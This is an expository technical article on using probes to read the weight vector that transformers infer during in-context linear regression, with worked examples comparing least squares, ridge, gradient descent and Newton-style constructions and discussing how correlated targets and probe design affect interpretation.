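# Probing Transformers for the Weight Vector They Infer During In-Context Regression

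## In-context regression and the question a probe is meant to answer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It can learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. For example, after a few French words, each followed by its English translation, a language model will often translate the next French word correctly. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. It is harder to study in translation because no formula gives the right answer. In-context regression instead uses a well-understood problem from statistics, fitting a linear rule to example pairs and predicting the label of a new input. There are formulas for the right answer and for the quantities a textbook method computes on the way to it, so researchers can look for those quantities inside the trained network. They do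 this with a probe, a small separate model that they train to predict one chosen quantity from the network's internal state.

### The task

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set the pattern that many later studies follow. For each sequence, they draw a task vector w from a standard Gaussian distribution in d = 20 dimensions, draw inputs x_1, x_2, … from the same distribution, and compute each label as the inner product y_i = w·x_i. The transformer reads x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, …, x_query and is trained to predict w·x_query. The task vector never appears in the input. Training minimises the squared error at every prefix of the sequence, so a single network learns to predict from different numbers of examples, starting from none. Some studies also add Gaussian noise to the labels.

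Their network had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. After 20 examples, when least squares makes no error, its squared error (divided by the dimension) was 0.02, and after 40 examples it was 0.0006. The network cannot have reached this accuracy by recalling task vectors from training. Training included about 32 million of them, and even the best one for a given test problem would leave an error of around 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 distinct task vectors, the error stayed similar, although the best stored vector would now have left about 0.5. So the network has some procedure for turning examples into predictions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that this makes it look from the outside like any learning algorithm. Ordinary least squares also takes in a dataset and returns predictions, so one could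 call it an in-context learner too. The difference is that the transformer's procedure came from training and was not written by a person.

### What there is to read inside the network

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text in a language model. In the regression task, each token is an input or a label, so two examples and a query make five tokens. Garg and colleagues pad each label with zeros to the length of an input, then use a learned linear map to turn each input and padded label into a vector of 256 numbers.

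Each layer updates the vector at every position in two stages. Attention gathers a weighted mix of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the parameters as storing a general procedure and the activations as storing what the network has extracted from the current prompt. Any estimate the network holds of this sequence's w must therefore be in the hidden states, which vary with the sequence, because the parameters are the same for every sequence.

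Most of these models use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at y_1 therefore cannot depend on the second example. Both examples are first available at y_2, so a researcher who wants the weights that fit them has to probe there or later. The query comes after the examples, so the state at y_2 cannot depend on it, and any information about the weights there was computed without the query. Probe results at the query position itself are harder to interpret, because the state there may contain only the finished prediction.

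Zhang and colleagues use a different layout, with each x_i and its y_i in one token. They also drop the softmax, the function that normalises attention weights, which makes the model simple enough for proofs.

### The textbook quantities

Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The moment vector is X^T y, the sum of each input multiplied by its label. The least-squares weights minimise the total squared error on the examples:

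w_LS = (X^T X)^† X^T y

The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. When the problem is underdetermined, with fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit exactly and the pseudo-inverse picks the shortest. The ridge weights come from adding a penalty λ on squared length:

w_ridge = (X^T X + λI)^(-1) X^T y

Gradient descent arrives by steps instead. On half the squared error, ½‖Xw − y‖², one step of size η is

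w_new = w − η X^T (Xw − y)

Papers differ on whether to divide the error by the number of examples, which only rescales η.

A problem small enough to do by hand will serve throughout. Take two examples in two dimensions: x_1 = (1, 0) with y_1 = 2, and x_2 = (1, 1) with y_2 = 1. The moment vector is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). The matrix X^T X has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying that inverse by (3, 1) gives least-squares weights of (2, −1). They fit both labels exactly. Gradient descent from zero with η = 0.5 moves first to half the moment vector, (1.5, 0.5). There the gradient is (0.5, 1), so the second step lands on (1.25, 0). For the query (1, 2) the methods disagree:

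| Method | Weights | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, −1) | 0 |
| Gradient descent, one step | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Gradient descent, two steps | (1.25, 0) | 1.25 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The first step from zero is always a multiple of the moment vector, and its accuracy as an estimate of w depends on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that with many noiseless examples whose inputs have covariance Λ, the moment vector divided by the number of examples is close to Λw. If the inputs have unit variance in every direction, Λ is the identity and a single step can land near w, but it cannot if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Even when Λ is the identity, a step computed from only two examples can be far from w, and here it gives the second weight the wrong sign.

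Further steps reduce this error at a rate that depends on the condition number of X^T X, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the two-example problem, that ratio is about 6.9. With η = 0.5, each step shrinks the error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue by only about a fifth.

### Why ridge is the best possible answer

Suppose the task vector w comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² in each coordinate, and the labels have independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Under squared error, the best prediction is the average label given the examples and the query. Since the label is linear in w, this average is the inner product of the query with the posterior mean of w, which is the average of w given the examples.

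Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the result is a density for w proportional to

exp( −‖Xw − y‖² / 2σ² − ‖w‖² / 2τ² )

This is again a Gaussian, so its mean is at its peak. We can find the peak by multiplying the exponent by −2σ² and minimising the result, ‖Xw − y‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². This is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². The weights shrink more towards zero when the labels are noisier and less when the prior is wider. If noise and prior have equal variance in the two-example problem, λ is 1 and the best prediction for (1, 2) is 1, even though the weights (2, −1) fit the examples perfectly and predict 0.

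As the noise goes to zero, the ridge solution approaches the shortest least-squares solution. The first example alone fixes the first weight at 2 and carries no information about the second, whose prior mean is zero. The posterior mean is therefore (2, 0), which is also the shortest vector that fits the example.

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that the ridge penalty that best matched their trained transformer's outputs was the Bayes-optimal one at every noise level they tried. This shows what training achieves, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes its predictions, because any network that succeeds fully at this training objective has to produce ridge predictions, whatever method it uses.

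### Two ways to get a weight vector out of a model

The outputs alone will yield a weight vector. Hold the examples fixed, submit T different queries q_1, …, q_T with T much larger than d, and record the model's predictions p_1, …, p_T. Then fit a linear rule to the predictions, as if the model were the unknown function:

w_implied = argmin_w Σ_k (p_k − w·q_k)² = (Q^T Q)^(-1) Q^T p

Here Q has the queries as its rows and p contains the predictions. The resulting weights are the model's implied weights, which *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls induced weights. Suppose a model has read the two examples and outputs 2 for the query (1, 0), −1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 2). Its implied weights are (2, −1), and it is behaving like least squares. Outputs of 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 for the same queries would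 instead match one step of gradient descent.

A transformer's output need not be linear in the query. When it isn't, the implied weights are the best linear approximation over the queries the researcher chose, and the error left over from the fit measures how rough that approximation is. The choice of queries matters in practice. Garg and colleagues found that their model was accurate on queries of roughly the usual length and tolerated rescaling fairly well, from a sixteenth of that length to twice it, with accuracy declining slowly outside that range. They also read off the weights by differentiating the output with respect to the query. Over 1,280 random sequences, the gradient pointed almost exactly along w once there were at least d examples. With fewer, it pointed along the projection of w onto the span of the example inputs, which is the least-squares weight vector when the problem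 has no noise.

The other way to estimate the weight vector is to decode it from the hidden states. A researcher freezes the trained transformer (the backbone), runs it on many sequences, and stores the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position. For each sequence she also computes the target v, such as the least-squares weights. She then trains a probe g to minimize the average of ‖g(h) − v‖² and tests it on held-out sequences. The probe's output on a new sequence is the decoded weight vector. A linear probe has the form g(h) = Ah + b.

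Probing was used to study language before it was applied to regression. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to work that tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations. They caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information. A probe can also find only a property that the researcher has chosen beforehand, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as an inherent limitation of the method. Regression therefore suits probing unusually well, because textbooks supply a list of candidate properties with exact values.

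Implied and decoded weights are used to answer different questions, and one can exist without the other. Any model that returns numbers has implied weights, even if it never forms w in making its predictions. Conversely, a probe may decode an accurate weight vector from a layer whose contents have no effect on the output.

Both also differ from the output of a model trained to predict w itself, where the estimate can be read without a probe. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies this task under the name in-context weight prediction, with written-out reasoning steps that correspond to the iterations of an optimisation algorithm.

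### What matching outputs leaves open

A program that inverts X^T X and one that runs gradient descent for a thousand steps both reach (2, −1) on the two-example problem, up to rounding. Their predictions match on every query, so their implied weights match too, and more queries cannot distinguish them. A model's outputs reveal that it uses an iterative method only if it hasn't converged, either because it was stopped early or because it is too shallow to finish.

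Researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from networks that all predict well. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that one attention layer without softmax can perform a step of gradient descent, and that training such layers on regression leads to the same solution or one very close to it. Fu and colleagues argue that standard transformers progress much more like Newton's method, which improves an estimate of the inverse of X^T X and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. The disagreement has continued, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) still summarises much of the literature as having found basically gradient descent. This is partly because the clearest results concern simplified models. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence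 Models* (2025), it remained unclear whether those results carry over to standard transformers, which have softmax attention, causal masks, feed-forward networks and normalisation layers.

The ambiguity also arises outside regression. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. One circuit looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. Another builds a compressed summary of the whole sequence and uses it to steer later layers. They show that, for suitable architectures, either circuit can in principle predict unseen sequences optimally.

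The same gap affects the larger claim that trained networks can contain optimisers of their own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and defines it by its internal structure. It must search among possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Input-output behaviour can't establish this, because a network that solved for the weights directly would give the same predictions without searching. The claim by von Oswald and colleagues that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers" therefore needs evidence from inside the network, as does the extension of the hypothesis to next-token prediction in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023).

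## Choosing which quantity to decode

Researchers usually choose which quantity to probe for by hypothesizing that the transformer runs a certain algorithm. If it does, it must compute a certain quantity along the way, and a probe should find it. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) calls such a quantity an intermediate, meaning something the network uses in its computation that is neither an input nor an output. This reasoning is weak because a network can carry out the same algorithm through different intermediates, and because two intermediates can be so closely correlated that a probe for one succeeds by reading the other.

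### What each algorithm computes, and where

Setting a transformer's parameters by hand so that it runs an algorithm can show where a quantity should appear. Akyürek and colleagues did this for gradient descent that uses one example at a time. In their construction, attention first copies x_1 to the position of y_1, so that one hidden state contains both. At that position, the next layers compute the current prediction w·x_1, subtract y_1, multiply the difference by x_1, and subtract a multiple of the result from w. Attention then copies the new weights to the position of the next input, where an inner product gives the prediction. Each additional example needs another group of layers. The weights occupy d entries of the hidden state, so a linear probe could read them exactly, first at the label and then at the next input.

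Since the first step of gradient descent on all the examples at once gives only a multiple of the moment vector, and a linear probe can rescale whatever it reads, "the first iterate" and "the moment vector" are the same target under two names. The second iterate is different:

w_2 = 2η X^T y − η² (X^T X) X^T y

The target depends on X^T X and on η, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand and has to fit first.

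Closed-form ridge regression needs X^T X and the moment vector separately, and then has to divide one by the other. The pieces are easiest to see in one dimension, where Zhao gives the least-squares estimate from two examples as

ŵ = (x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2) / (x_1² + x_2²)

The numerator is the moment vector and the denominator is X^T X, so the denominator is another quantity to look for. A transformer has no division operation, but layer normalisation divides a hidden state by its standard deviation, and Akyürek and colleagues use it for division in their constructions. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* tested whether, in trained models, the scaling inside layer normalisation tracks the variance of the example inputs. Over five training runs the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.99, and the two runs with the lowest correlations also had the largest prediction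 errors.

In more dimensions the denominator is a matrix to invert. The Sherman-Morrison formula builds the inverse up one example at a time. Start with A = λI, whose inverse is I/λ, and for each new input x update

A_new^(-1) = A^(-1) − A^(-1) x x^T A^(-1) / (1 + x^T A^(-1) x)

In the two-example problem with λ = 1, the inverse starts as the identity. Its rows are (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) after the first example, and (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6) after the second. Multiplying each inverse by the moment vector at that point, (2, 0) and then (3, 1), gives ridge weights of (1, 0) after both examples. The weights don't change because (1, 0) already predicts the second label correctly. A probe for the inverse would therefore detect an update that would not show up in a probe for the weights.

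Akyürek and colleagues' version of this algorithm keeps the whole inverse at one position, which takes space proportional to d². A small enough hidden size rules this out before any probing. For d = 8, a symmetric inverse has 36 distinct entries, and no linear probe can recover 36 independent numbers from a hidden state of size 16. Yet Akyürek and colleagues found that a hidden size of 16 was enough for ridge-like predictions at d = 8. Fu and colleagues found that 32 was enough to match least squares at d = 20, where the inverse has 210 distinct entries. These small networks therefore don't write out the full inverse in one hidden state.

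Fu and colleagues' own construction shows how to avoid it. Newton's method improves an estimate M_k of the inverse by the rule

M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k (X^T X) M_k

starting from a multiple of X^T X. The position of input x_j never holds M_k itself, only x_j and the product M_k x_j, which is 2d numbers. Each layer performs one iteration at every position. The labels play no part until the last five layers, which multiply each M_k x_j by y_j and add up the results to get the weights M_k X^T y. In the two-example problem, the stored vectors converge to (1, −1) and (0, 1). Weighted by the labels 2 and 1, they sum to (2, −1). During the iterations, no single position contains any information about w beyond one label, so a probe for w at one position would fail there although the network is only a few layers away from producing it.

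In the proof, every position can attend to every other. Under a causal mask, early positions would have only an incomplete X^T X. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension for the case where examples far outnumber dimensions, but they don't prove it.

### Predicting without a weight vector

A network can also give the right answer without ever forming w. For a query q, the least-squares prediction is

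q^T (X^T X)^(-1) X^T y

Multiplying from the right produces the weights first. Multiplying from the left produces one coefficient per label instead. In the two-example problem, the query (1, 2) equals −1 times (1, 0) plus 2 times (1, 1), so the coefficients are (−1, 2) and the prediction is −1·2 + 2·1 = 0. This is the same answer that the weights (2, −1) give, but that vector appears nowhere in the calculation. The coefficients depend on the inputs and the query, and the labels come in only at the last step. (The vectors in the Newton construction would serve for either order: their inner products with the query are −1 and 2.)

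Kantamneni and colleagues describe the one-dimensional case. After a single noiseless example, a network can compute w = y_1/x_1 and multiply it by x_2, or it can compute x_2/x_1 and multiply it by y_1. The second route gives the right y_2 without computing w. They trained 25 small transformers on this kind of task and found that the larger ones usually encoded w linearly, while probes often couldn't decode w from the smaller ones. This doesn't show that the smaller ones took the second route, since they also tended to predict less accurately.

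A third possibility is that the network encodes some function of w. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that a network that stored only w² could still compute the size of wx as √(w²x²). They searched for low-degree polynomials in w that a linear map of the hidden state could match, and found signs of a quadratic encoding in three of the 25 models.

Trained attention layers do weight labels in this way. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models and found that the parameters settled into a pattern so regular that two numbers per attention head, ω and μ, describe the whole predictor:

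ŷ = Σ_h μ_h Σ_i a_i(ω_h) y_i

Here a_i(ω) is the softmax weight on example i, which grows with ω times the inner product of x_i and the query. With two heads, training produced opposite signs: ω near ±0.13 and μ near ±3.5, for five dimensions and 40 examples. When ω is small, the softmax weight is approximately (1/n)(1 + ω(s_i − s̄)), where s_i is the inner product of x_i with the query and s̄ is the average of these. The constant parts of the two heads cancel, leaving

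ŷ ≈ (2ωμ/n) Σ_i (s_i − s̄) y_i

Apart from the subtracted average, this is one step of gradient descent with a coefficient 2ωμ of about 0.9. The layer computes this by comparing the query with each input, and no position contains the moment vector.

von Oswald and colleagues show how several steps can work without stored weights. Their construction rests on a rearrangement of the loss. If a step changes the weights by Δw, the new error on example j is

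(w + Δw)·x_j − y_j = w·x_j − (y_j − Δw·x_j)

so one can leave the weights alone and subtract Δw·x_j from the label. Each token contains x_j and a label entry, and each layer performs this subtraction at every token. Attention never needs Δw itself for this. Starting from zero weights, Δw·x_j equals η Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j), a sum of labels weighted by inner products between inputs, which is what attention without softmax computes. The query token has a label entry too, which starts at zero and ends as minus the prediction. With η = 0.5, the two-example problem goes as follows:

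| | Label entry 1 | Label entry 2 | Query entry | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 |

The predictions exactly match those of one and two steps of gradient descent, but the iterates (1.5, 0.5) and (1.25, 0) never appear. Each example token instead holds a residual, the part of its label that the steps so far haven't fitted. With noiseless labels, this residual equals (w − w_k)·x_j. Recovering a weight vector from these residuals would require solving another regression problem, which a linear probe can't do.

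A trained single layer is so close to this construction that averaging the two sets of parameters, after correcting for an arbitrary scale, left the loss unchanged. Deeper models beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant in which each layer also replaces the inputs x_j with (I − γX^T X)x_j. For a five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit a separate η and γ for each layer, and anyone computing residual labels as probe targets would have to do the same.

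A failed probe for w is therefore evidence only against the versions of gradient descent that write w into the hidden state, and the next step is to probe for the residual labels. Fu and colleagues go further, remarking that transformers "do not explicitly learn such a weight vector". A model trained to output w, as in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), must produce the vector, so it is a useful test of whether a probe can find one.

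The table lists what to look for under each version. It assumes that inputs and labels alternate, except for label updating, which needs each input and its label together, so in the alternating layout the network has to bring them together first.

| Algorithm | Quantities to decode | Where they should appear |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, weights stored | X^T y | Last label, then the query |
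| One gradient step, labels weighted | The prediction only | Query |
| Several gradient steps, weights stored | Iterates w_1, w_2, … | Last label, with later iterates in deeper layers |
| Several gradient steps, labels updated | Residual labels and the running prediction | Each example and the query, one step per layer |
| Closed-form ridge | X^T X + λI or its inverse, X^T y, then the ridge weights | Last label, with the weights in deeper layers than the rest |
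| Sherman-Morrison updating | Running inverse, the divisor 1 + x^T A^(-1) x, ridge weights so far | Each label in turn, with later examples in deeper layers |
| Newton's method | M_k x_j, then M_k X^T y | Each example input, one iteration per layer; the weights in the last few layers |

The last layer at the query position is a poor place to look for any of these quantities except the prediction. In the small one-variable model in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), the final layer has 204 numbers, and one at the last position dominates the output.

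### How far the targets overlap

A probe for w may succeed even if the hidden state contains only the moment vector, because the moment vector is correlated with w. The strength of this correlation depends on the data, and it has a simple form in the standard setting.

Let the labels be noiseless, and let w and the inputs be standard Gaussian. Write S for X^T X and m for X^T y, so that m = Sw. A linear probe that can read only m predicts w as Bm, and the best choice of B is

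B = E[w m^T] (E[m m^T])^(-1)

Since w is independent of S and has identity covariance, the first average is E[S]. Each example adds x_i x_i^T to S, with average I, so E[S] = nI. The second average is E[S²], a sum over pairs of examples of x_i x_i^T x_j x_j^T. The n terms with i = j average (d + 2)I each, and the n(n − 1) terms with i ≠ j average I each. Together they make n(n + d + 1)I. So B is the identity divided by n + d + 1, and the share of the variance of w that m explains is

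R² = n / (n + d + 1)

With d = 4, the formula gives 0.44 for four examples and 0.89 for 40. A linear probe that scores 0.89 for w after 40 examples may therefore be reading only the moment vector. Akyürek and colleagues ran their probes on four-dimensional problems, so the overlap affects how to interpret their results. At d = 20 and n = 40, the values Garg and colleagues used, the score falls to 0.66. The formula also gives the score for m when a state contains only w. A nonlinear probe could rescale m according to its length and might score slightly higher than the formula predicts, so its baseline has to come from a simulation.

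The overlap grows with n because S/n approaches the identity. Every iterate of gradient descent then points along w too, so the targets are indistinguishable on an easy problem with many examples.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the sensible target is the shortest least-squares solution, since no network could know the rest of w. Its average product with m is still nI, but its variance per coordinate is only n/d where that of w is 1. Dividing by this smaller variance gives

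R² = d / (n + d + 1) for n ≤ d

The overlap rises again as n falls below d. With a single example, both vectors lie along x_1, and the overlap is 0.67 at d = 4. The two formulas agree at n = d, where the overlap reaches its minimum of d/(2d + 1), slightly less than one half. In noiseless problems, the two targets are therefore easiest to distinguish when there are as many examples as dimensions.

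Kantamneni and colleagues met the same difficulty in their main study, where transformers predict the motion of a mass on a spring. They considered three numerical methods, each with its own intermediate matrix, and linear probes decoded all three matrices, with best R-squared values of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. To test whether one matrix could explain the scores for the others, they built artificial hidden states from the third matrix alone and probed those. The scores for the other two matrices were close to those from the real network. They concluded, partly from interventions, that the network probably uses only the third method and that the other two matrices can be decoded as by-products. Similar artificial states are easy to make for regression. Running the whole probing procedure on states generated from m alone gives a baseline score for w, which the score from the real network should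 exceed.

### Separating the targets

A more direct remedy is to decode only the part of w that m doesn't predict. In the standard setting, that is

u = w − m / (n + d + 1)

In other settings, one can fit a linear regression from the moment vector m to the target on the training sequences, separately for each number of examples, and subtract its prediction from the target. The residual u is uncorrelated with m by construction, so a linear probe that uses only m scores zero.

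A state that contains w perfectly and nothing else also does badly on u, because u is a mixture of w and m and the probe can't subtract m without being given it. By the same algebra, such a state has an R-squared of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), or 0.11 at d = 4 and n = 40. Giving the probe m as an extra input beside the hidden state fixes this. A state with w then scores 1, and a state with only m still scores 0. The score is the share of the variance left unexplained by m that the hidden state explains, and it can be much lower than the raw score. For example, if m and the hidden state together explain 0.95 of the variance of w in this setting, the score on u is 0.55.

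The other approach is to change the data until the targets come apart, which means training the backbone on the changed data too. Correlated inputs work if the covariance varies between sequences. If it is the same in every sequence, the probe's linear map can learn to undo it, and the overlap still climbs towards 1 as examples accumulate. Fu and colleagues used a suitable design in their experiments on harder problems. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance are 100 and half are 1, and the directions they belong to are random for each sequence. If a is the average eigenvalue and b the average squared eigenvalue, the derivation above becomes

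R² = n a² / ((n + 1) b + d a²)

| Inputs | d | n | Share of w that X^T y explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 4 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Standard Gaussian | 4 | 40 | 0.89 |
| Standard Gaussian | 20 | 40 | 0.66 |
| Covariance redrawn per sequence | 4 | 40 | 0.47 |
| Covariance redrawn per sequence | 20 | 40 | 0.40 |

In this design the overlap can't exceed a²/b = 0.51, however many examples the sequence contains. A linear probe that scores 0.9 for w is therefore using information beyond the moment vector.

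Label noise separates a different set of targets. Without noise, and with at least d examples, the task vector and the least-squares weights are identical, so probing can't distinguish them. Noise makes them differ and moves the ridge weights away from both. It doesn't help distinguish the ridge weights from the moment vector, though, because the optimal penalty λ grows with the noise and the ridge weights approach X^T y/λ, a multiple of the moment vector. Moderate noise is therefore most useful.

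Noise also makes the least-squares weights a risky target when the number of examples n is close to the dimension d. X^T X is then often nearly singular, and its inverse amplifies the noise so much that the weights have infinite variance when n and d differ by at most one. A few extreme sequences would dominate the loss of a probe trained on squared error. The ridge weights at the Bayes-optimal penalty have bounded variance, so they are the safer target.

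## Building and fitting the probe

After choosing a target, researchers must decide which hidden states to give the probe, how many probes to fit, what kind of function to use and how many sequences to run. These choices determine how much of the computation the probe does itself. A probe that can add up numbers from forty positions, or multiply two numbers, may produce an accurate moment vector even if the network never computed one.

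### Where to read

Under a causal mask, only the last label, y_n, and the query after it can attend to every example, so a probe at a single position has to read at one of them. The network makes no prediction at y_n, so the state there is free for other uses. But in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue that when a model predicts at every input, the weights for predicting y_i are probably best stored at x_i, the only position that combines all earlier examples with the current input. This favors probing the query. Attention at the query can also collect from every earlier position directly, so the network need not assemble the weights at y_n first. Fitting separate probes to input tokens and label tokens, as Guo and colleagues do, is safest because failing to recover the weights at one is little evidence that they are missing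 from the other.

No attention follows the last layer, so its output at y_n can't affect the prediction at the query. A probe may decode an accurate weight vector from that output, but the network can't be using that copy to make the prediction.

Akyürek and colleagues let the probe learn which positions to use. Each of the 80 positions in a sequence of 40 examples has a learned score, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the probe takes the weighted average of the hidden states as input. The scores are the same for every input sequence, so they show which positions the probe relies on for a given target. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023), which compares ordinary transformers with ones that apply the same layer repeatedly, uses the same kind of average.

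Averaging the label states combines information across positions, so a probe on the average can decode a quantity that the network has not gathered at any one position. Take the two-example problem, with x_1 = (1, 0), y_1 = 2, x_2 = (1, 1) and y_2 = 1. Suppose the network has only multiplied each input by its own label, so that the two label states contain (2, 0) and (1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5), which is half the moment vector X^T y, so a linear probe can decode X^T y perfectly although no position contains it. A probe on the y_2 state alone could decode only (1, 1). Pooling is therefore a good way to search for a quantity, but showing that the network has gathered it at one position requires probing that position. The average should also stop at the nth label, since later states draw on further examples.

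Joining the states of all positions end to end is even more permissive. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) did this in one of the experiments in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, which studies TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. With 80 positions of 512 numbers each, the probe would have 40,960 features and access to all the information available to the network.

### One probe or many

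Akyürek and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. With 16 layers and 40 examples, that makes 640 probes for one target. Guo and colleagues share each probe across all positions of the same kind, so their 12-layer network needs only 24 probes.

A shared probe is a stricter test, because it succeeds only if the network writes the target in the same format at every position. It can also fail simply because of scaling. Softmax attention computes averages, so a network that attends equally to n examples ends up with X^T y/n, not X^T y. Separate probes can absorb the factor n, but a shared linear probe can't, since it would have to multiply the state by a number that changes with position. The target for a shared probe should therefore be X^T y/n. Dividing by n also balances the fit better across sequence lengths. In the standard setting, with Gaussian inputs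 and task vectors and no noise, each coordinate of X^T y has variance n(n + d + 1). For d = 4, the variance rises from 36 after four examples to 1,800 after 40, so the longest sequences would dominate a shared fit to X^T y.

A second difficulty is that hidden states can carry information about position. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied small transformers on several synthetic tasks, including six-dimensional regression. They describe the hidden state of a network that has recognised a task from its training as approximately the sum of three parts: an average for the position, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token. A probe with one intercept can't remove an average that varies by position. If the target's mean also changes with position, the probe can score well by decoding position alone.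 For example, a diagonal entry of X^T X has mean n and variance 2n, where n is the number of examples. Over sequences of one to 40 examples, a hidden state that encoded only n would explain 0.76 of the entry's variance. The remedy is to subtract each position's mean from both the hidden states and the target before fitting.

Sharing one probe across different numbers of examples, n, slightly reduces the confusion between targets. For d = 4 and one to 40 examples, when the state contains only the moment vector, separate probes explain 0.74 of the variance of w on average, while a shared probe explains 0.64 because it can't adjust the scale to n. A practical compromise is to fit separate probes at a few values of n and apply each, unchanged, at the others. If the probe fitted at 20 examples still works at 30, the format is the same at both.

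### What a linear probe cannot do for itself

A linear probe can rescale and add features but can't multiply them together. This limitation is useful for regression because no linear map from the raw inputs and labels predicts any of the main targets at all.

If the task vector w, the inputs and any label noise are independent and distributed symmetrically about zero, as zero-mean Gaussians are, then flipping the signs of w and the noise leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The flip also changes the sign of every label, and therefore of X^T y, the least-squares weights and the ridge weights, but it doesn't change the inputs. The product of any target coordinate and any input coordinate is therefore as likely to be a as −a, so its average is zero.

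If we instead flip the signs of the inputs and the noise and keep w fixed, the labels change sign again but X^T y does not, because both factors in each x_i y_i change sign. In the two-example problem, the inputs become (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), the labels become −2 and −1, and the moment vector is still (3, 1). The fitted weights also stay the same, as does w. So the product of any target coordinate with any label also averages zero.

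A linear probe depends entirely on covariances like these. When all of them are zero, its best prediction is the constant zero and its R-squared is 0, no matter how many sequences the researcher uses. The first embedding is itself linear, so the result carries over to the states before the first layer. If a linear probe decodes X^T y from a later layer, the layers below must already have multiplied inputs by labels. (That alone doesn't prove that training taught them to, which is why studies compare with random networks.)

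The argument fails if the inputs have a nonzero mean. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional, with mean 1 and variance 1. Without noise, the average label is w times the average input, and a linear probe that uses only the average label explains n/(n + 1) of the variance of w, where n is the number of examples. With ten examples, that fraction is 0.91, even though computing the average label doesn't require multiplying inputs by labels.

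### What a nonlinear probe can do

Even a small network can multiply. Akyürek and colleagues use the following approximation to build multiplication into a transformer, and it works just as well inside a probe. GeLU is a smooth activation function, and for small a and b

ab ≈ √(π/2) · [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)]

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.0195 and the true product is 0.02, so three hidden units are enough to approximate one product. A sequence of 40 four-dimensional examples contains 160 products of an input coordinate with its label, which would take 480 hidden units. Akyürek and colleagues' nonlinear probe has 512. If it received every number in the sequence as a separate feature, it could compute the moment vector from the raw data.

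But their probe first averages over positions, which severely limits it at the input layer. The average of several noiseless examples is another noiseless example. In the two-example problem, the average input is (1, 0.5) and the average label is 1.5, which is exactly what the weights (2, −1) predict. Whatever the fixed position weights are, the network after the average receives only one number that depends on w, so it can explain at most 1/d of the variance of w, which is 0.25 for d = 4 and 0.05 for d = 20. A higher score at a deeper layer must therefore come from the transformer's computation.

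If a hidden state contains X^T X and X^T y separately, a nonlinear probe can compute the least-squares weights from them, even though the transformer hasn't computed those weights at that point. A linear probe would fail on the same state. Fitting both kinds of probe at every layer is the most informative practice. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the state determines the target, but the network may not have finished the calculation, or it may have finished and stored the result nonlinearly.

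Transformers can encode the weight nonlinearly. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained a two-layer transformer on the simplest case, one example in one dimension, with a method that encourages sparse, modular connections. Several neurons correlated with the weight and encoded it nonlinearly, but none determined it alone. Inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed part of the encoding, so a probe should take the whole state as input.

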